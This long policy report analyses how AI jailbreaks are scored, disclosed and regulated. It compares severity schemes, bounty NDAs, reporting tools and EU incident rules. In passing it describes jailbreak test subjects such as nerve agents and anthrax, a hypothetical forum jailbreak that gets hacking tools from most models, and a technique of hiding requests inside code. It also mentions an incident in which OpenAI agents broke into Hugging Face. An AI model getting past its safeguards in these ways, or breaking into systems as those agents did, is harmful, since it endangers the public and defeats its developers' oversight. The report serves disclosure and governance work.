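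In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and the average quality of the answers is 80%:

10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95.

Fidelity contributes 2.4 points to this total, retargetability 2, vendors 1.5 and models 1.05. Vendors count for more than models because separate companies build their safeguards independently, so a technique that works against several vendors probably exploits a common weakness.

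The data come from five standard tests of whether a jailbroken model will give instructions for making methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent or anthrax, or reproduce the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter novel. To earn a bounty, an answer must score at least 80% on the Harry Potter test or 70% on any of the others. The technique must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral or Command R, because 0DIN considers those models too likely to break their own rules.

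The formula has no term for what attackers could already do. A perfect answer to the Harry Potter test scores as high as a perfect answer about anthrax, even though the novel is available in libraries. The formula also penalises a jailbreak that works on only one model. If a technique gets flawless answers from one of 31 models on one subject, its score is at most about 3.5, even if that model is the most dangerous one in the world.

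The bounty thresholds also limit how much quality can affect the ranking. If the average quality of accepted jailbreaks stays between 70% and 100%, fidelity can change their scores by at most 0.9 points, whereas a jailbreak that affects five vendors scores 2 points more than one that affects a single vendor. Among the jailbreaks that 0DIN accepts, the score therefore mostly measures reach. That suits a programme that must compare thousands of jailbreaks and warn several companies about the same weakness, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

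### One jailbreak on all four schemes

Suppose somebody posts a prompt on a public forum, and it works on 8 of 10 models tested, from 4 of 5 vendors. A novice can paste it in once and get a program that floods a website with traffic, a scanner for well-known flaws, or a tool for guessing weak passwords. The programs work well, but equally good ones are free to download. Since 0DIN's standard tests don't include hacking, the 0DIN score here is calculated using these three tasks as the tested subjects and an assumed average quality of 90%.

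| Scheme | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain 0, so scoring stops | CJS-0 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gain 0, with high scores for scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery | Handle it through normal policies |
| CNAS | Many prompts in one field, one exchange, already available help, openly published prompt | No overall grade, but low on the axis that measures danger |
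| 0DIN | 10 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.9) | 8.9 out of 10 |

Newspaper readers would be confused to see an 8.9 and a CJS-0 side by side, but both scores follow correctly from their rules. The high score is useful to the four vendors' engineers because the same prompt may work on more dangerous requests that nobody has tried yet. An official who has to decide whether attackers are better off than before can use the zero.

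The zero could be wrong, because the assessor has tried only three tasks and found free tools for each. If the prompt would also make the strongest of the eight models find flaws that no tool can find, the correct capability gain is much higher. Assessors should try a new jailbreak on the hardest tasks the model can do before they record a zero. A high score from 0DIN is a good reason to do this quickly.

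### Should developers grade their own jailbreaks?

A developer has reason to prefer a low grade, because a severe jailbreak brings bad publicity, pressure to restrict the model and perhaps a call from the government. On Anthropic's account of its own tests, the June jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, which is the most convenient result for the company.

The rule that reviewers may only raise a level doesn't solve this problem, because the developer's staff still choose the four scores used to calculate the level. They can also end the process at the first step by deciding that existing tools do just as well.

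*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's response to Anthropic's proposal, compares this to software vendors maintaining the system that scores their own flaws. It recommends moving the work to an organisation with broader membership, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives in it, as do the National Security Agency, the standards agency NIST, banks and universities, so the companies would still have a say in the scoring without controlling it.

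The Forum's framework is a smaller step in this direction. Several companies now share the same definitions, which should stop any one of them from changing them to suit itself. But the framework grades the Forum members' own models, and all of them would benefit from a lenient baseline.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade severity. This is the strongest answer to the conflict of interest, but governments have interests too. An agency that has already restricted a model will be reluctant to conclude that the jailbreak was trivial, and one that wants domestic companies to succeed may be reluctant to conclude that it was serious.

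Developers still have to do some of the grading, because they know the most about the model and can act within hours. A sensible arrangement would let the developer assign a provisional grade and require it to give an outside assessor the prompts, the answers and the list of tools it used for comparison. The assessor could then run those tools to check the most important claim, that they do just as well, which is much easier than judging the developer's honesty.

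### Do different people give the same grade?

Any scale used by both companies and governments should lead them to similar grades when they look at the same evidence. Anthropic published its draft with worked examples, but neither the draft nor CNAS's proposal includes data on how often independent assessors agree. 0DIN avoids part of the problem by scoring answers automatically, so the same answer gets the same fidelity score every time. However, the software may still give a high score to instructions that wouldn't work.

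Testing whether graders agree would take few resources. If Anthropic and CAISI each graded the same 50 jailbreak reports and gave 35 of them the same level, they would agree on 70%. But if both put most reports in the lowest two levels, they might match half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it would be (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, which most researchers would consider moderate at best. A study should also report how often only one of the two gave a zero for capability gain, since that disagreement can change the result the most.

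Until someone does this, a CJS level is best read as a summary of one assessor's reasoning. It can still help when a company and an agency disagree about the overall level, because they can compare their four scores and see whether they differ about the danger of the answers or only about how easily others will discover the jailbreak.

### Real use, linked flaws and other fields

The history of CVSS suggests that people will use a severity score for decisions it can't support. For years, US government agencies set their deadlines for repairing flaws largely by CVSS score. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that a federal directive has now replaced those deadlines with a procedure called SSVC. Agencies now consider, among other things, whether attackers are already exploiting a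 flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and whether the attack can be automated.

None of Anthropic's four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A public, easy technique that criminals ignore could get a higher severity level than an obscure one that a criminal group uses every day. At least for closed models, developers could look for evidence of use in their logs and report it alongside the grade.

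The danger also depends on what the model can reach. As the newsletter Resilient Cyber points out, jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can operate a company's servers by itself, even if the prompt is identical. CVSS has Environmental metrics for such differences, but Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't adjust jailbreak scores for their own systems, because most never did so with CVSS scores.

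Separate scores can also understate the danger when an attacker combines weaknesses. SC Media's *Stop patching by score* describes two flaws in Cisco software. The first gave an outsider a privileged account, and the second turned that account into full control of the device. The second had a CVSS score of only 7.2, which was accurate for that flaw alone. Anthropic's rule about linked jailbreaks would let reviewers account for the combination if they know about both jailbreaks. They may not if an attacker uses one company's model for the first half of a task and a competitor's for the rest.

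A severity grade also doesn't measure how much fixing the jailbreak would hinder defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh their models' benefits to defenders, because so many hacking skills can be used for both attack and defense. A developer that acts on the grade alone could block a lot of useful work to fix a medium-severity jailbreak.

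Finally, Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks, while CNAS's axes could apply to any field. 0DIN has expanded its scoring to more fields, and *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists seven modules that cover illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. A company that received reports of a hacking jailbreak and a biological one would have no common scale for deciding which to fix first.

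Extending capability gain to biology would be difficult. A tester can run an exploit on a spare computer, see within minutes whether it works, and compare it with a free tool. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon that way, so assessors would have to rely on expert opinion or check the answer for expected details, as 0DIN does. Wrongly scoring a jailbreak zero would also be more dangerous in biology, because a single success could kill a great many people. An assessor who isn't sure whether a biological jailbreak adds any capability should therefore not be allowed to stop at the first axis.

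## Who should be told about a jailbreak, and when?

A jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it, but a developer often can't block it until somebody reports it. Security researchers have long faced the same problem with software flaws. They usually handle it through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies first and publishing after an agreed period for fixing the flaw.

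AI companies follow only parts of this practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report a jailbreak, and that the channels that pay can permanently bar them from discussing it. Both have worked on breaking safeguards. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard of 1,500 attacks. They know the reporting channels well, but they would benefit from better terms for people who report jailbreaks.

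### How disclosure works for software

Take a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records:

1. The researcher who finds the flaw sends the maker a private report, including the steps to reproduce it.
2. Both sides keep the flaw secret for a limited period, called an embargo, which traditionally lasts a few months. The researcher can still privately warn other companies whose products share the flaw.
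3. The company writes a repair and sends it to its customers.
4. The researcher and the company publish a description of the flaw. If the company has done nothing, the researcher can publish once the embargo ends.

The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act. Publication also tells the hospitals why they need to install the repair.

If many products share a flaw, one researcher can't easily negotiate with all their makers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes and embargoes with the affected companies, and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC runs a reporting platform called VINCE and can give a flaw a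 CVE number, a public identifier that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

### Why jailbreaks don't fit this model

Publishing a jailbreak of a closed AI model helps customers less than publishing a software flaw does, because they have no patch to install. It can still help other developers check their own models, and it lets the public see how long the company took to respond. But it also carries more risk than publishing most software flaws.

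The same prompt may work on several companies' models, which makes it harder to decide when to publish. Suppose it works on five, and each company has an 80% chance of blocking it within 90 days. If those chances are independent, there is only a 33% chance (0.8 to the power of 5) that all five will have blocked it by then. A researcher who publishes on day 90 will probably expose at least one model. If she waits for every company, she can't publish until the slowest one has blocked it. If one of the five is an open-weight model, she could wait forever, because people can keep running the old version.

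Repairs are also less complete, because a classifier that blocks one technique may miss a reworded version of it. Someone who reads about an old jailbreak may be able to adapt it, so publishing after the repair isn't always safe.

The evidence of a jailbreak can also be harmful. A researcher can demonstrate a software flaw by breaking into her own computer. But proving that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent requires getting it to give the explanation, which anyone who sees an uncensored screenshot can then read.

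### What the companies' terms allow

Programmes that pay for jailbreaks are recent. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month, Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. By 2026 the main channels had these terms:

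| Channel | Who can use it | Payment | Can the researcher publish? | Can the researcher tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | The terms make no exception for this |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings | Not clearly |
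| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks are outside their disclosure programmes | None | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

The last two rows are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description from August. Anthropic confirms that it opened a programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms.

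Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted researchers free access to a version of its latest model with its current classifiers, along with a secret list of harmful biological questions. Researchers earn the full reward only if their jailbreak produces detailed and accurate answers to a wide range of these questions. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to say which models they tested or to reveal a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

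OpenAI's bounty began with separate rounds for particular products. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) accepted applications for three weeks. It now accepts them on a rolling basis, and OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it added GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full reward for a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The NDA for that round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed this condition in August.

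Both bounties are mainly for universal jailbreaks in biology. A researcher who found a narrow jailbreak like the one that took Fable 5 offline would earn little or nothing. OpenAI has a separate public bounty for other safety problems, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying that jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix. The second condition could exclude some of the most serious jailbreaks, since a weakness that runs through the whole model may have no such fix.

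*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google recognises four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Google sends reports about forbidden content, which is what a misuse jailbreak produces, to other channels.

### Why would one company write such different terms?

Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak and eventually publish it, but it can keep a biological one secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government's order and needed to show it could handle reports.

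Disclosure should depend on the subject of the jailbreak as well as the timing. If a published cyber jailbreak reveals a software flaw, defenders can patch the software, but they can't respond as quickly to a pathogen. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and answers from a biological jailbreak secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say, a year after the fix, that she once broke a particular model.

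Anthropic takes a more open approach when its own AI finds flaws in other people's software, and says it aims to follow the industry's disclosure norms in those cases. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company keeps a public ledger of its findings and reveals the details of each one when its disclosure period closes. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the report. The hash doesn't reveal the report's text, but anyone who later sees the report can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

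Jailbreak researchers could use the same method. A researcher could publish a fingerprint of her report on the day she submits it, then show the report to an independent auditor after the developer fixes the jailbreak. She could then prove that she found it first, and the public could learn how long the developer had known about it, without anyone publishing the prompt. Bounty programs' NDAs would probably have to allow this explicitly.

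### What the critics object to

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to NDAs. They say a researcher has to either keep her findings secret indefinitely or stay out of the programme, and if she stays out, she may post the jailbreak on social media. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 and earlier created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

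Some researchers seem to be staying away. The essay cites Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where most of the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was critical and one person with relevant interests balked at the NDA. A few comments can't show how many skilled people have declined. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing how many applicants drop out when they see the NDA.

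Researchers outside a bounty program have even less to rely on. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have read the message and acted on it without telling him. But he had no way to find out, and a researcher in that position can't tell whether publishing a warning would endanger anyone.

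Good contacts at AI companies help only somewhat. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and he says that companies listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are and decide on their own when to fix the problems. The companies don't guarantee that they will act at all.

The essay exaggerates a little when it says that people outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a chemical or biological jailbreak. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites anyone to email the company about jailbreaks, and so does the policy for its public security bounty, which gives a different address. But neither page explains how Anthropic will grade a jailbreak or when the sender may publish it.

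Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. First, NDAs should cover only harmful answers and full prompts. They should let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a reasonable deadline has passed, and let them tell governments and any other affected developers about it. Second, developers should publish their rubrics for grading jailbreaks and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Third, they should accept reports all year in every dangerous field. Fourth, they should regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with each other.

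Under the proposal on appeals, a company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and the company would have to count it in published statistics. Readers could then see whether a company kept giving jailbreaks lower grades than the experts did.

### The case for secrecy

Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the company says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers to receive reports through the tools built into its products. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

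Both sides are partly right. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiments support the reply, at least for attacks similar to known ones. But the repair to Fable 5 took more than two weeks, and a lasting repair can easily take longer. Such delays would justify a longer embargo, or a temporary restriction while engineers work on the problem, but they don't justify making reports difficult to send, because the engineers need to know about the jailbreak.

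The paper also reports an attempt to use Google's built-in tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. She can also fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in her country. Neither option has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of questions.

Secrecy is easier to defend when the outputs are hazardous. Even a general description may help a skilled attacker, since "hide the request inside a computer program" is close to a working technique. Because repairs are partial, the description may stay useful after the developer has blocked the original version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this, so their narrower NDA would still cover prompts and answers.

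The real disagreement is therefore about the less dangerous information. Governments and companies already publish some of it. The UK AI Security Institute announced that it had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, which told the public something important about the model's safeguards. An independent researcher should be able to say as much once the developer has had time to respond. One reasonable approach would set a different schedule for each kind of information:

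| Information | Affected developers | Government testers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists, and how severe it is | Immediately | Immediately if it seems severe | After the repair or a fixed deadline |
| How the technique works | Immediately | When they need to assess it | After the affected developers have repaired it, and in less detail for biology |
| Working prompts | Immediately | When they need to reproduce it | Only if they would give attackers nothing new |
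| Dangerous answers | Only as much as they need to confirm the report | Only specialists who need to check them | Never |

The fixed deadline in the first row matters most. Without it, a developer could keep a jailbreak secret by never declaring the repair finished.

Telling the government about a jailbreak immediately can lead officials to act before they know how severe it is. In June, Amazon's warning led officials to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 before anyone had published a comparison with weaker models. An early warning is more useful if it comes with an independent estimate of severity, even a provisional one.

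### Are companies afraid to keep records?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also keeps companies quiet. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help prove negligence. If a company acknowledges a jailbreak report and somebody uses the jailbreak to kill people a month later, the victims' lawyers could use the report to argue that the company knew about the risk.

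The evidence cited for this concern among companies is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. The episode shows that the company is concerned about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. OpenAI also pays people to send it written evidence of jailbreaks, which would be an odd choice if it mainly wanted to avoid having records.

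Ignoring a report of a jailbreak may not protect a company. The researcher still has her email and the automated reply, and a court might consider silence worse than a slow fix. Even so, the company's lawyers may prefer not to invite such reports.

Having no channel for reporting jailbreaks is also risky. According to the essay, Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid option may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other researchers may publish in anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public, and they see this as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

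### Legal protection for researchers

People who look for jailbreaks usually have to break the developer's rules, which forbid asking for harmful content. Many companies handle a similar problem in software security by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow certain conditions.

Anthropic's disclosure policy contains such a promise, but it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks. It protects people who research vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy". In the same policy, Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of models from the scope but asks people to email the company about jailbreaks. A cautious researcher could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants her report but hasn't promised to protect her. Anthropic alone also decides who has acted in good faith.

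Even a clear safe harbour might not protect researchers enough, because the policy includes a promise not to sue but doesn't mention suspended accounts. Someone testing jailbreaks will look like an attacker to the company's monitoring systems and could lose access halfway through her work. Participants in the biological bounty avoid much of this problem because Anthropic gives them a separate version of the model for authorised testing.

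Academics have been asking for better protection for independent researchers for several years. In March 2025, a group of 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy called on developers to provide it and to build shared systems for reporting flaws (Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*). The group's paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, attributes gaps in flaw reporting to the lack of a reporting culture, a shortage of channels such as bug bounties, and the absence of legal protection for outside testers.

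Cohen and Sherrets supported the proposal on HackerOne's behalf in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. HackerOne runs bounties for developers, including Anthropic, so it would gain business if more developers started programmes. Its experience with safe harbours for ordinary software is still relevant.

Anthropic's open cyber channel meets several of these demands for one model. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of the other companies is right, most developers had changed little by August 2026.

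### Do developers warn each other?

A researcher who has signed an NDA with one company may not be able to warn another about a jailbreak, but the first company could do it for her. Anthropic's bounty terms restrict what participants can tell others, but they let Anthropic share submissions to further its safety research.

The main route for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (which include jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum has since set up confidential channels meant to protect the companies' trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

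In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that member companies had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improve safety protocols, and develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum did not report how many jailbreaks its members had shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or how many fixes resulted.

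Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. The two accounts could both be true, since outsiders wouldn't see a confidential exchange. Outsiders also can't tell whether a typical report reaches the other companies, or how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much members use the agreement, which the Forum could provide without revealing any prompts.

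The agreement also doesn't include every frontier developer. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four flagship models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

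Meserole, the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share. He also asked that channels focus on important information, because too many technical reports could obscure it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against combining information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, since a single system for all three may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

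### Would an independent clearinghouse work better?

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreak reports from everyone. A researcher would prove her identity and submit one report. The organisation would grade it against a standard rubric, with outside specialists checking dangerous answers, and then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help her publish and pay her a bounty funded by the developers. 0DIN already does part of this by buying jailbreaks and warning the affected companies.

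The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long repairs take. Repair times would be especially valuable because developers rarely publish them. The number of jailbreaks could mislead people, though, because a company that welcomes researchers will receive more reports than one that ignores them, and may look less secure. Alongside the count, the clearinghouse would need to publish how much testing each model had received.

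Secure storage would be harder. To grade jailbreaks, the organisation would have to hold working attacks on the world's most capable models, including some that had not yet been fixed. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would therefore have a reason to break in. The organisation could delete prompts after each fix and keep models' answers about biology on computers with no internet connection, but its staff would still need to use the newest reports, which would be the most dangerous.

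Meserole recommends strengthening existing channels because he thinks that would be faster than building new institutions. He represents the companies a clearinghouse would monitor, but his argument about speed is reasonable. CERT/CC already has staff, procedures and relationships with software companies, so extending its work may be easier than creating a new organization.

### FLARE-AI

In July 2026, researchers from universities and other organisations released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. They had studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC.

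The 12 reporting systems had little in common. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or whether the person had used it through the website, the API or another company's product. Developers said they needed those details to fix the flaw. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, though recipients considered this essential for deciding which reports to handle first.

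Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' products could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI replaces these with one:

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the tool directs her to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence may be a crime.
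2. She fills in six required fields and as many optional ones as she likes, up to about 30. The tool shows only the questions that apply to her case.
3. It produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive the report, and she chooses among them. She can also download the report and send it herself.

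FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which makes it a less attractive target than a full clearinghouse. But it doesn't grade jailbreaks, negotiate embargoes or pay anyone, so that work is left to the recipients. If a report goes to CERT/CC through VINCE, experts there will review it and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They could also issue a CVE number. Customers can't patch a closed model, but a business that has built a product on one could use the warning to add its own filter or switch to another model.

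The tool was still a demonstration at its release. Longpre and colleagues describe a system that can send one report to dozens of organisations, but Zhu and colleagues say that only a few had agreed to receive reports directly at that stage. For the rest, the tool gave the reporter a list of suggested recipients and a file to send them.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These sessions show that the form became easier to use, but not that developers will respond to reports, and a lack of response was Barton-Cooper's problem with xAI. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

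## What do laws and governments require when safeguards fail?

Researchers who report jailbreaks usually do so voluntarily, and developers can usually choose whether to tell a government. Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but these laws define an incident mainly by the harm it has caused.

Suppose that tomorrow a tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets a released model to write exploits, and that nobody has used it in an attack. The developer's duties would depend on where it does business:

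| Rules | Must the developer report the unused jailbreak? | Deadline if it leads to serious harm | Who can order a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Not as an incident, but it may have to update its risk report | 2 to 15 days | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The law relies on disclosure and fines |
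| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | The law relies on disclosure and fines |
| US federal policy | No | No general deadline for AI developers | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply |

### What counts as an incident in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

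The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a tester gets a dangerous answer and reports it, none of these results has occurred.

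In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) similarly separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could cause harm. But that guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it only hints at how the Commission would read the definition for those models.

The exact deadlines are in the safety chapter of a code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that signatories can use the code to show they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. A signatory must send its first report within:

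- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. A company could delay the deadline by not looking for incidents, so the code directs signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. After the initial report, they update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

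The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, and how the company is responding. The company can explain the root cause later, including which prompts got past which safeguards. Officials may therefore hear about an attack within days but wait much longer to learn how the jailbreak worked.

The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and under the code, the Act's definitions take priority. If a thief uses a jailbreak to copy a company's files without damaging anything, the developer could argue that no serious incident has occurred.

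Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents. Although those agents were acting on their own, a break-in by a person using a jailbreak would have to meet the same definition of a reportable incident.

### Jailbreaks that have harmed nobody yet

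The code has a separate term, "near miss", for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A universal jailbreak for hacking that nobody has used plausibly counts as one. A signatory doesn't have to file an incident report about a near miss, but it may have to update its Model Report, the document that explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. It must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation.

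The company should finish the update within a "reasonable" time and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it. The company's own managers must approve an update before it counts as confirmed. If reassessing the risk and getting approval took six weeks, the AI Office could first hear about the jailbreak in the seventh week, and the company might still have met every deadline.

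The company also decides first whether a jailbreak undermines its explanation. Anthropic considered the jailbreak reported in June minor, so by that assessment it would have had nothing to update.

Outsiders can alert the AI Office directly, but the three channels described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) suit independent jailbreak researchers poorly. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. The third channel is for companies that have built a product on someone else's model. A researcher with none of these connections could report to the developer, but the developer would then decide whether the AI Office needs to know.

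### Can the Commission take a model off the market?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider comply with certain duties, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat this condition, so a withdrawal request only has to meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the law requires less evidence for requesting a withdrawal than for requesting a better classifier. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, and a provider that wanted to keep its model online would have good reason to challenge this reading.

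Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This process could have suited the dispute over Fable 5, where Anthropic eventually offered a new classifier. But the dialogue is optional and the article sets no minimum length, so in principle the Commission could act quickly.

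Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

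So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests asked how companies use outside testers and how they monitor models after release. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model.

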